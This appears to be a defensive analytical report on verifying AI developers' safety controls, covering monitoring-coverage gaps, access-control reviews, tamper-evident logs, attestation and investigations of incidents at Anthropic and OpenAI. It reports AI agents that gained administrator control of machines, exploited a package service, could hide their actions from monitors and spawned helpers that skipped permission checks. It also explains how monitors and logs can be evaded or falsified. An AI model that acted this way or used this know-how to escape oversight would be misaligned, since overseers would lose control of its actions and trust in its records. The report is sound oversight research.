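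After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 look for harmful biological content in what people had sent during the affected period. ai.rud.is describes this as a review of retained transcripts, so it could not have covered anything Anthropic had deleted. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmful and harmless uses.

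The red-teaming transcripts are the weak point in this review. Anthropic admits that a person with harmful aims could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026, and a red-teaming job would have given that person an excuse to ask dangerous questions. By the 3/n rule, 30 clean transcripts support only the claim that fewer than about 10% were concerning, so about 35 of the 378 could have been. The review also depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses harmful content, which Anthropic could estimate by counting how many transcripts of known red-team attacks the model flagged.

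Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to The Next Web, it also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar failures exist, and has raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". Raising the assessment seems right, since the failure produced no sign for eleven months.

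### How high coverage can miss the most important runs

OpenAI's statement that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored and the finding that its reasoning monitors did not run on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face incident can both be true, because those evaluations may have been a tiny share of the traffic. For example, if a developer has a million agent runs in a month and 900 are cybersecurity evaluations, it can leave all 900 unmonitored and still have 99.91% coverage.

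The evaluations may also have been outside OpenAI's total. Charnock and colleagues cite its figure as an example of high coverage within one category of activity that leaves gaps elsewhere. OpenAI may instead have counted a run as monitored if any monitor read it, even if the one that read the model's reasoning did not. A percentage therefore needs a description of the traffic it covers, the unit of counting and the type of monitor. GovAI recommends publishing separate figures for different types of deployment, which would have made a category with no monitoring easy to see.

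An outside estimate of OpenAI's monitoring coverage is much lower than OpenAI's own. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to test the monitoring, separately from their investigation of the Hugging Face incident. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that, for models no weaker than GPT-5.5, only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. That leaves at least 6% ineligible, 60 times the limit OpenAI had stated. The two organizations' estimate and OpenAI's figure may cover different traffic or dates, so they don't prove that OpenAI's was wrong. Eligible traffic also includes traffic that a monitor could have read but did not, so the share actually monitored may have been lower.

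The researchers also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents, and a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and that OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools. Running one seeded test in training and another in evaluations would be a quick way to confirm that the extended requirements are in force.

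### Apollo's four claims about OpenAI's models

In November 2026, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research agreed to investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims, in which "subversion" means this covert behaviour, and will have access to selected models, training records and monitoring systems.

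One claim is that training did not encourage subversion. Apollo can test this by searching the training tasks and rewards for cases in which a model scored better by deceiving a monitor or hiding its reasoning. Comparing versions of the model saved during training would help show whether its behaviour changed after such cases. For example, Anthropic found that a technical error had made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to a grader.

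Apollo will also assess the claim that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion. The natural test is to give models opportunities and incentives to subvert their instructions in situations that are hard to distinguish from real work. A model may behave well only because it recognises a test. Apollo would therefore need to check whether its test material, or something similar, had entered the training data. The Next Web reports that some of Anthropic's evaluations leaked into training data after a mechanism meant to exclude them repeatedly failed.

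Seeded tasks can test the claim that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Apollo could instruct a model to pursue a harmless secret goal alongside its main task, then count how often monitors notice. Some of the tasks should be easy enough for the model to complete without writing down any reasoning. In METR's tests, monitors caught 52% of misbehaviour on average without access to the model's reasoning and 80% with it, so they would miss much more misbehaviour by a model that could act without written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at working without written reasoning, and has more control over what it writes when it does reason in writing. A good result for one model may therefore not hold for its successor.

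The remaining claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, is the hardest to establish. Apollo can review the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged, search a random sample of unflagged transcripts, and plant test attempts to measure how many the pipeline misses. But it can only search recorded activity. If 6% of agent traffic left no usable record, Apollo could not learn what the agents did there by reading transcripts.

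## What can a review of access controls prove?

A direct check describes a measure on the day of the test. The developer may change a setting the next morning, and a verifier who wants current evidence then has to test again. An access control review might make an old test result last longer. The argument goes like this:

1. The measure worked when somebody last tested it.
2. Since then, nobody could have changed it without approval.
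3. Nobody has approved a change.
4. So the measure still works.

A verifier who tested the bug-fixing agent's firewall in March could vouch for it in June by reviewing permissions and approvals, without attempting another connection.

The conclusion follows only if a measure also keeps working as long as nobody changes it. A firewall usually will, but a monitor can stop when its disk fills up or a password expires. A measure can also fail because its surroundings change. Somebody may register a web domain that a test treats as fictional, or the developer may put a more capable model into a sandbox that contained earlier models only because they never found its flaw.

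A review of access controls cannot broaden the original test. If the tester tried 20 of a developer's 200 environments, a review can at best show that the result still holds for those 20. Provided the developer keeps good records, it is easier to find out whether anybody approved a change than to establish that nobody could have made one without approval. At a busy company, somebody will often have approved changes, and the verifier then has to decide which ones call for a new test. Most of the work goes into establishing that nobody could have made an unapproved change, because a single overlooked account makes that claim false.

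Doubts about these assumptions add up. Let *p*₁ be the chance that the test result was wrong, *p*₂ that somebody could have changed the measure without approval, *p*₃ that the verifier overlooked an approved change, and *p*₄ that the measure failed without anyone changing it. Then

P(the measure still works) ≥ 1 − (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄)

If *p*₂ is 10% and each of the others is 5%, the verifier can be at least 75% confident in the firewall. This lower limit holds even if one fault undermines several assumptions at once. The true probability is probably higher, since most people who could change a firewall don't change it.

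### Finding everyone who can change the firewall

The reviewer first identifies the parts of the measure. For the firewall, these include the rules, the software that installs them, the list of exemptions and the log of changes. Some parts may be hard to find. While working at Anthropic, METR found that a setting outside the monitor could greatly reduce the chance that the monitor would read an agent's traffic. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A reviewer who listed only the people in charge of the monitor would have missed everyone who could change that setting.

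Next, the reviewer lists every person, AI agent and service account (an account that a program uses) with power over any of these parts. The list should come from the running system, because the written policy describes only who ought to have access. Suppose the policy for the firewall names two network administrators and one program that installs new rules. The reviewer might find the following:

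| Who can change the firewall | Number of accounts | In the written policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Network administrators | 2 | Yes |
| The program that installs new rules | 1 | Yes |
| Engineers who kept their access after an old project ended | 3 | No |
| Staff who can add people to the administrators' group | 5 | No |
| Engineers who can edit the code that the program installs | 40 | No |
| AI agents that can edit the same code | 12 | No |

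The policy lists three accounts that may change the firewall, but 63 can, most of them indirectly. For example, staff who can add members to the administrators' group could add themselves at any time, even if they have never worked on a firewall. To find such routes, the reviewer checks who controls each account on the list, then who controls those accounts, and continues until no new names appear. Being able to reset passwords or restore an old backup also counts as control.

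The reviewer then examines the approval rule. If changes need approval from two people, the quickest way to test the rule is to submit a harmless change with only one approval and see whether the software refuses it. This is a direct check, so even a review of permissions benefits from some testing. The reviewer should also look for emergency overrides and for people with two accounts, who could approve their own requests. Duties should be separated for the same reason, so that someone who can change the firewall cannot also edit the log of changes.

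Finally, the reviewer checks that every change was approved and that every approved change was made. An unapproved change may be tampering or carelessness, while a missing change may mean that somebody never made an important repair. The reviewer also checks that each change matches what was approved, since an engineer with permission to open one connection might open ten.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors working inside a developer examine similar material: the permissions of internal agents, and records of what those agents can reach and how staff request and approve increases in access. They also suggest testing whether agents can obtain computing power that nobody granted them.

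### Controls on one date and over a period

A reviewer needs the history of permissions, because a list printed today does not establish who could have changed the firewall last month. An administrator may have given a colleague access one Monday and removed it that Friday. The reviewer also needs evidence that people followed the approval rule throughout the period under review.

Accountants make this distinction in SOC 2 reports, in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on a company's controls over security and related matters. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report covers both their design and whether they operated effectively over a period, often six to twelve months. For a two-person rule, a Type I auditor might read the rule and inspect the settings of the approval software. A Type II auditor would also select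 changes from the period and check each one for both approvals.

Type II evidence is much more useful for the argument from restricted access, because that argument covers everything that happened since the last test. But auditors commonly work from samples. If four of 400 changes skipped approval, a random sample of 40 has only about a 34% chance of including any of them. Where the records allow it, a program should check all 400 changes against the approval records.

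In a SOC 2 audit, the company describes the system that the auditor examines, so a favourable opinion on its public product may not cover the cluster where its internal agents run. A verifier can't tell from a SOC 2 certificate alone whether a particular sandbox is covered.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of developers that disclose security certifications. It reports little evidence that outside assurance also covers a developer's wider organisational controls or compliance with its own safety framework.

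### What developers disclose

Anthropic described its access controls in May 2025, when it introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needed access to model weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The access expired automatically. Anthropic also required a cryptographic signature on every change to code repositories that held weights or security infrastructure, and extra reviews of some changes. It made particular teams responsible for critical parts of those repositories.

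Temporary access makes a review much easier. If 50 accounts have standing access, which lasts until somebody removes it, a reviewer covering 90 days has to examine 108,000 account-hours for possible misuse. If access is limited to twelve approved sessions of two hours each, the reviewer has only 24 hours to examine, but still has to check that nobody could get access in another way. For model weights, the access list should also include everyone who can read the files, even if they can't change them, because read access is enough to steal them.

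Anthropic held a SOC 2 Type II certification in 2025, but the outside audits it described for its new protections had examined their design. Anthropic was only then activating these protections, so they could hardly have had a long record of operation. It also said it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, but didn't say how many there were. That number is important to a reviewer because every bypass is a possible counterexample to the claim that nobody could have acted without approval.

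Anthropic also said that the protections did not aim to stop "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. An access control review would list these people first. Two-person approval should make theft harder for them, but Anthropic did not claim that it would be enough to stop them.

At the end of August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing model weights or customer data. This was part of a security effort that began in April, in which Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. Anthropic gave no figures for the accounts removed or remaining, so an outsider can't tell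 whether the reduction was large.

The examples that Charnock and colleagues give from OpenAI and Google mostly concern what agents may do rather than who may change those limits. One is OpenAI's rule on isolating model-written code. Google, the parent company of Google DeepMind, describes a rule engine that examines each action an agent proposes, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user to confirm. A reviewer would want to know who can edit those rules, since anyone who can edit them could switch off the protection. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks both provide for outside evaluations, but OpenAI's does so only "when available and feasible" and Google DeepMind's only "as appropriate".

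### Good permissions around a broken measure

Stricter permissions would probably have made no difference in the Anthropic incidents of 2026. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test machines were online. A reviewer could have confirmed that only authorised staff could change the setup and that none of them had changed it, but the machines would still have been connected to the internet.

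Anthropic's training environments, the scored tasks on which a model practises during training, offer a larger example. In April 2026, Anthropic froze all changes to them for roughly a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems that included broken tasks and misconfiguration. Training environments aren't containment measures, but the same reasoning applies to a sandbox, because preventing changes to it also preserves any faults it already has.

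Approved changes can still cause faults. The setting that disabled Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers on its contractor platforms also stopped them from logging, which an approver could easily have overlooked. Changes can also cause faults in combination, because two people may approve each one correctly without either of them knowing what the whole system now does. Anthropic traced its accidental training on models' private reasoning to several misconfigurations, and found other problems that came from messy code building up over time.

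A flaw in the software is equally hard to find by reviewing permissions. Nobody had granted the OpenAI agents the power to take control of the package service, so an accurate list of authorised administrators would not have shown that the agents could change it.

A review of access controls can still miss activity that a measure does not cover. The employee whose agents deleted jobs on a sensitive cluster did not have to switch off Anthropic's monitoring, because it did not cover that work. A reviewer could find such gaps by comparing a list of everyone who can start agents with the monitored accounts, which would mean looking beyond the people who administer the monitor.

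An access control review is good evidence about unauthorised change but weak evidence about almost everything else. If the firewall passed a thorough test in March, the review makes deliberate interference by a single employee since then much less likely, and it identifies the changes that should prompt another test.

### When agents hold the permissions

Engineers often set up firewalls and sandboxes through a code file that a program reads and applies. Anyone who can get a change into that file can change the firewall or sandbox, and at Anthropic that increasingly means an AI model. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production codebases. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company used Claude Opus 4.6 in areas including security and deployment safeguards, both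 with and without human operators. Anthropic considers it a threat that models writing critical code might insert security vulnerabilities, either in pursuit of harmful goals or by mistake.

A verifier reviewing such a system has to know which agent did what. Some of Anthropic's agents, including one that reviews code, have their own service accounts. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* describes these accounts as single-purpose, with the fewest permissions the job requires and no human identity attached. The verifier can then use the log to tell the agent's actions from an employee's. If an agent instead uses an engineer's credentials, its actions are logged under only the engineer's name. A two-person rule may then provide very little protection, because one engineer's agent could write a change and the engineer could approve it without reading it, or a second agent could approve it using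 an engineer's credentials.

Agents can also pass on their permissions. In the case of the deleted jobs, ai.rud.is reports that old instructions caused the main agent to start the helpers that ran without the usual permission checks, so no employee had to decide that day to let them skip those checks. The reviewer's list should therefore include everything an agent can start and the permissions those helpers would have.

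AI models also approve changes or help people review them. In 2025 Anthropic used Claude to assist with reviews of routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files, and by August 2026 it had an automated review of infrastructure code before changes took effect. This helps reviewers keep up with the volume of code, but the model that reviews a change may miss the same problems as the model that wrote it. If two independent reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous changes, both will miss only 1%. But if the second misses 80% of what the first missed, as a copy of the same model might, 8% will get through. People are also poor second reviewers when they don't trust the warnings. Anthropic found that its staff had dismissed some flags on training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

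The speed of agents is another difficulty. Anthropic cites a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research organisation, in which companies took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider, and argues that even a few days is too long when agents act so quickly. Periodic reviews can also be too slow. An agent might gain a permission, use it and lose it within minutes, and a reviewer who compares permission lists every quarter would see no change. Reviews of agents therefore need a continuous permissions record that the agents cannot edit.

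Even a perfect record of permissions lists only those the developer knows about. In an engineering article on how it contains its products, Anthropic says that many of its most surprising security failures have occurred in containment. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to establish whether agents can obtain credentials or data beyond what their tasks require, which means letting an agent try. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of the US Congress complained that Anthropic had not fully answered their question about which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. An access control review would provide an initial answer, which an escape test could correct.

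### Internal audit

Access control reviews have to be repeated, and a developer's internal audit department could do this. Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as independent assessment of a company's governance, risk management and controls by a team that reports directly to the board. Because of that reporting line, the head of engineering can't quietly drop an unwelcome finding. Internal auditors can also examine sensitive systems without sending data outside the company, and they stay long enough to see whether fixes last. Listed companies and banks routinely have internal audit departments, but most of the AI developers that Stelling and colleagues scored got no credit for involving internal auditors.

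The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a reason to change this. It requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing their risk controls and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but lets them choose who does the assessment.

Auditors usually examine high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of access controls and logging to stay current for longer than audits of models, because the controls change more slowly. That may be optimistic at a company where AI agents write much of the infrastructure code. Gomez and colleagues also describe quicker options, including one-off reviews that take six to eight weeks and continuous auditing, in which software looks for problems in near real time. Permissions suit continuous auditing because a program can compare each night's list with the previous night's and flag every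 new name for an auditor. The annual review can then focus on indirect routes to access, which are harder to find.

The obvious objection to internal audit is that it amounts to "marking one's own homework", in Gomez and colleagues' phrase. Reporting to the board protects auditors from pressure from the managers they review, but not from a board that would prefer good news. Staff who move from the security team into internal audit may also have to review controls they recently helped to build, so the company should make them wait before reviewing those controls.

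Honest auditors can also look in the wrong place. Before its 2017 data breach, the US credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and incident-handling procedures, but investigators found that it had failed to fix known vulnerabilities, which the attackers then used. Equifax could still have passed an audit of its paperwork. Internal auditors who review a firewall should therefore spend some of their time trying to get a connection through it.

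Gomez and colleagues favour a team in which a permanent chief auditor works with outside specialists. This should help with independence, but the extent depends on what the outsiders see. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions and mostly did not inspect the sensitive evidence itself.

Anthropic has also tried an AI reviewer. According to The Next Web, it gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and included the model's review of the August 2026 risk report in that report. A model can read far more than a human auditor, which would help trace thousands of permissions. But Anthropic's models hold some of those permissions, so a person or an unrelated program should repeat at least part of the work.

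Developers could make internal audits more useful to outsiders by publishing how many accounts can change each important measure, how many changes those accounts made during the audit period, and how many of those changes lacked approval. These figures would give an attacker little help. An embedded evaluator could later compare them with the system's own records, so it would be risky for a developer to invent them.

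## What can tamper signals prove?

An access control review shows who could have changed the firewall since its last test, in March. Tamper signals provide evidence of whether anyone did. If no one did, the March result probably still holds, however many people had permission to edit the firewall.

Most digital tamper signals compare a record from the day of the test with one from today. Anyone who can change both records can hide a change to the firewall, so it matters who keeps the older one.

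### File fingerprints

A hash function computes a file's fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same fingerprint. The verifier computes the fingerprint of the firewall's rule file in March, keeps it somewhere the administrators can't reach, and compares it with a new one in June.

If the two fingerprints match, the two files are identical. To conclude that the firewall is also unchanged, inspectors must know that the firewall is actually using that file, that the fingerprinting program reported the June fingerprint correctly, and that no other file, such as a list of exemptions, can affect what the firewall blocks. Treaty inspectors would find it hardest to establish that the program reported correctly, because the country under inspection owns the computer. Mittelsteadt also suggests obfuscating the code,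 which means scrambling it so that people struggle to understand it and therefore to alter it usefully. That would have to happen after the inspection, since inspectors need to understand the code too.

Fingerprints also miss temporary changes. An administrator who lifts the block on Monday and restores it on Friday leaves exactly the same file behind.

### "Still running" messages

An unchanged monitor may still be switched off. To catch this, a developer can have the monitor send a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals to another machine, which raises an alarm if the messages stop.

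The developer has to decide how many missing messages should trigger the alarm. A monitor that reports every minute sends 1,440 messages a day. If the network loses 1% of them, an alarm for every missing message would cause about 14 false alarms a day. Waiting for three missing messages in a row cuts that to about one every two years, but delays the alarm by two more minutes. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so false alarms would be more frequent than one every two years.

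A heartbeat shows only that the part of the program that sends heartbeats is working. The monitor could send heartbeats on time for months while receiving no transcripts. A better message includes the number of transcripts the monitor has read since the last one, which the receiving machine can compare with the number that agents produced. It should also include a fresh random number from the receiver, so that nobody can pass off an old message as a new one. Better still, the monitor could send the message only after flagging a harmless planted transcript, which would make each heartbeat a small direct check.

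### Hash-chained logs

A log of changes would show that somebody lifted the block on Monday, unless that person also edited the log. A hash chain makes such edits visible. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording what AI agents do, traces the method to Haber and Stornetta, who proposed it for time-stamping documents.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' permissions, uses a typical chain. Each row of the log contains a sequence number, the fingerprint of the previous row and its own fingerprint, which the software computes as

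hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ mᵢ)

where H is the hash function, mᵢ is the content of row i, and ‖ means joining the items end to end. Editing row 500 changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the copy in row 501. A checking program recomputes the chain from the first row and reports where it breaks, and whether the cause is a missing number, a bad link or a changed row. Companies can still erase personal data from such a log, because the chain covers a fingerprint of the data and not the data itself.

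However, somebody with full control of the log can edit row 500 and recompute every row after it. An ordinary computer can do this for a million rows in seconds. Cutting off the most recent rows is even easier, because the remaining rows still form a valid chain. To detect either change, the verifier needs an anchor, which is a copy of a recent fingerprint kept outside the log.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, periodically anchors its log by signing the latest fingerprint or storing it with a separate service. The interval between anchors determines how many recent entries someone could remove without immediate detection. If a developer's agents take 10,000 actions an hour and the developer anchors the log hourly, up to 10,000 entries are exposed at any time. A high-risk system could anchor its log after every privileged action.

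The separate service has to be outside the developer's control. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, a log within the operator's own systems may reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator. A technique that Schneier and Kelsey published in 1999 reduces the risk from intruders. The logging software replaces its secret key after every entry and destroys the old one, so an intruder who takes over the machine can't rewrite earlier entries unnoticed. The technique doesn't protect against an operator who kept a copy of the first key.

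### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

Confirming that one row belongs to a long hash chain can mean recomputing every row after it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software fingerprints every entry, then joins the fingerprints in pairs and fingerprints each pair, repeating this until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring fingerprint at each level. The auditor uses these to recompute the root and compares it with a copy from an independent source.

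A proof for a log of n entries needs about log₂ n neighbouring fingerprints. For about a million entries, that is 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total, according to the documentation of the logging software Quipu-Log. A billion entries would need only 30. The auditor therefore doesn't have to receive the rest of the log, which may contain trade secrets.

A similar proof establishes that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, in the same order, with new ones only at the end. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft internet standard for the certificates that identify websites, calls this a consistency proof. The draft also provides for outside services that sign checkpoints, descriptions of the log's complete state at one moment. *tlog witness*, a technical specification for such a service, requires the service, called a witness, to store the last checkpoint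 it signed and check a consistency proof before signing the next one. If the proof fails, the witness must not sign, and it may keep the request as possible evidence of misconduct.

Witnesses also make it harder for an operator to keep two logs, one for the auditor and one for the board, even if each log is consistent on its own. Suppose there are five witnesses, and the auditor and the board each require signatures from three. At least one witness would have to sign both logs, which an honest witness would refuse to do, so the operator would have to corrupt a witness.

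A witness that holds only fingerprints can prove that a log has disappeared but can't restore it. The IETF draft therefore allows witnesses to keep a full copy, although an AI developer may not want its agents' transcripts stored elsewhere.

### Attestation

All these signals come from software, and a compromised machine can report whatever fingerprint the verifier expects. Attestation moves this reporting to hardware that ordinary software cannot alter. As the machine starts, a protected component fingerprints each piece of software before it runs. When a verifier sends a random number, the component signs the fingerprints and that number together, using a secret key from the manufacturer. The verifier checks the signature, uses the number to confirm that the statement is fresh, and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.

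A verifier could use this to confirm that a machine had loaded the approved firewall, without trusting the firewall's administrators. The verifier would still have to trust the manufacturer, the secrecy of the key and whoever compiled the approved list.

Attestation identifies software but doesn't show that it works well. An approved monitor that misses most attacks will still pass. Attestation would also have confirmed that OpenAI was running the intended version of its package service, even though that version contained the flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited. If the fingerprints don't cover a program's settings, someone can use those settings to switch the program off without affecting the result. Because the hardware usually takes the fingerprints at start-up, they may not reflect later changes to the software.

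Research published in 2025 and 2026 shows that physical access to a machine can undermine its attestation. This matters little if the verifier is worried about an AI agent or a remote intruder, more if the worry is data centre staff, and most if it is a state that owns the building and has months alone with the equipment. A treaty inspector would need another way to find out who had handled the machine, such as physical seals and cameras.

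Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governance hardware doesn't need to resist all tampering as long as tampering leaves evidence, and compares this with how the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies nuclear activities. That standard seems sensible, but attestation alone doesn't meet it, because a forged statement with a valid signature looks the same as a real one. Ansari is also wary of relying on features that manufacturers built for other purposes. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own operations, but the counters are for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari compares three designs for measuring computer use and considers these counters the weakest against an adversary.

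### Unaltered, complete and true

To find out what the bug-fixing agent did, a verifier needs a transcript that is unaltered, complete and true. A transcript is unaltered if nobody has changed it since the software wrote it, complete if it includes everything the agent did, and true if its entries match what happened.

A hash chain with an outside anchor is good evidence that a transcript is unaltered. It is only partial evidence that the transcript is complete, because it can reveal that somebody removed an entry but not that the software never wrote one. It does not protect against false entries, which get valid fingerprints like any others. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for AI agents, excludes completeness from its goals and guarantees only the integrity of events that reach the recorder.

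Vendors can be less careful with these terms. LatticeFlow's *Audit Log Integrity (Claude Managed Agent)* gives the logs of Anthropic's platform for running agents full marks for completeness and immutability. LatticeFlow based these scores on the platform's documentation, without testing the platform. Its page notes that users can delete a session's entire history, so the perfect score for immutability means only that they can't edit or delete single entries.

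Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that even better signatures can't show that an unaltered log is complete. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent. In one possible history, the agent sent two emails, both with approval. In another, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both histories, and its signatures are valid. The claim is true only in the first history, but a method that reads only this log must give the same verdict on both, so it can avoid error only by reporting that the log can't settle the question.

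The auditor needs another record that the agent doesn't write. In an example Zhao constructed, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway lists four. Even this doesn't prove that the agent sent the fourth, because a person might have used the same account. Zhao also points out that a claim such as "the agent sent only approved emails" is much easier to refute than to confirm. One email from the agent that is missing from a complete list of approvals refutes it, but confirming it requires evidence about every email the agent sent.

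In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a separate record helps. In 28 runs, they made the software that operates an agent falsify its own log, either by leaving out a reply from the model or inventing a sentence. The log's hash chain still verified every time. A separate process had recorded the messages to and from the model, along with the programs that ran and the files that changed. Comparing the two records exposed all 28 falsehoods. None of the 16 agent frameworks Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

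Logs can also be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, left some of the model's requests out of its saved records in 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in those records showed that requests were missing.

Careful reading can miss more than half of altered records. Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people which records looked altered. The model that best distinguished altered records from originals identified 49% of the altered ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Human readers, voting in groups of three, identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. On 84 new runs, with all the rules fixed in advance, the automatic comparison with the outside record detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms.

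Dai and colleagues had to tune the comparison to reach that false alarm rate. In an earlier test, it flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, so they exempted some harmless discrepancies they hadn't anticipated. A developer would probably need to do similar tuning for each of its log formats. The tasks also lasted seven minutes at most, so it's unclear how well the method would work for agents that run for days. The outside record took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked, although Dai and colleagues put the necessary amount at 1.08 times.

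### The records of the Hugging Face incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which investigators had to check for missing and false entries on a much larger scale. The investigators, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it covered the roughly $400,000 cost of running its models. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers but could not question the main model involved, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of retrieving it themselves.

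The two sources to compare were a copy of the message board that about 1,200 agents had used, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files, and a set of agents' transcripts, which included their written reasoning. If the transcripts were complete, every message on the board should have been traceable to an agent's action in one of them.

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Tracing messages suggested that this set covered only a minority of the attack, and OpenAI estimated the share at roughly 30% in a larger test of its own. For the last visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. That brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators then traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen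 messages to the action that produced them.

METR estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, with about 10% missing. Because the sample was only 100, the true share of traceable messages could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. The test also covers only activity that left a message, so an agent that never posted would not have affected the result.

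Roughly 7% of the transcripts, at least 96, have entries that may not match what the agents did. All the cases the investigators found were small and easy to spot. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but couldn't rule them out. They expect the real share to be somewhat higher because their search missed some cases they already knew about.

They found no agent that had succeeded in changing earlier entries in its transcript. The transcripts therefore seem to have been largely unaltered, but incomplete and partly false. A hash chain would have protected false entries as well as accurate ones. It might have revealed some of the missing activity, but only where the software had written entries and then lost them.

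The message board wasn't a fully independent source either. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had gained administrator control of the computers that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed the board's contents in any important way, but can't rule it out.

### What silence is worth

Most tamper signals are silent most of the time. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a measure is broken even though its signal is silent:

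P(broken | silence) = P(silence | broken) × P(broken) / P(silence)

Suppose that 5% of measures are broken, that the signal catches 80% of breakages, and that it gives a false alarm for 1% of working measures. Out of 10,000 measures, a verifier would expect the following:

| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken measures | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Working measures | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |

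Of the 9,505 silent measures, 100 are broken, so silence lowers the chance that a measure is broken from 5% to about 1%. An alarm raises it to about 81%, which is a good reason for a direct check, but nearly one in five alarms would be false.

If the signal doesn't work, none of the 10,000 measures triggers an alarm, even though 500 are broken. The chance that a silent measure is broken is still 5%, so the verifier learns nothing from the silence. A signal that doesn't work looks the same as a working one that has detected nothing, so somebody has to test the signal too, for example by making a harmless change to a protected file and checking whether the alarm goes off.

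A longer silence adds little, because a signal that misses a fault on the first day will probably go on missing it.

### Common causes

A dead signal is most misleading when the same fault also breaks the measure. If signals die at random in 10% of measures, working or broken, the example has 1,000 dead signals, and the chance that a silent measure is broken rises from about 1% to 1.5%. If signals instead die only when the measure breaks, and do so in half of all breakages, there are only 250 dead signals, but the chance rises to 3.1% because they all belong to broken measures.

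Adding signals helps only if they fail for different reasons. With a second independent signal of the same quality, the chance that a measure is broken when no signal has fired would drop from about 1% to 0.2%. But if one breakage in ten disables every signal, 50 of the 500 broken measures will trigger no signal however many the developer adds, so the chance can't fall below about 0.5%.

In Anthropic's contractor-feedback gap, one setting switched off both the classifiers and their log. Dai and colleagues deliberately created another failure with a common cause. They had software report failed tests as passed, both to the model and in the agent's log. The false result then also appeared in the outside record of the model's messages, so the two records agreed. Only a separate record of how the test programs had ended revealed the failures, and it did so in all 11 runs where there was a failed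 test to hide.

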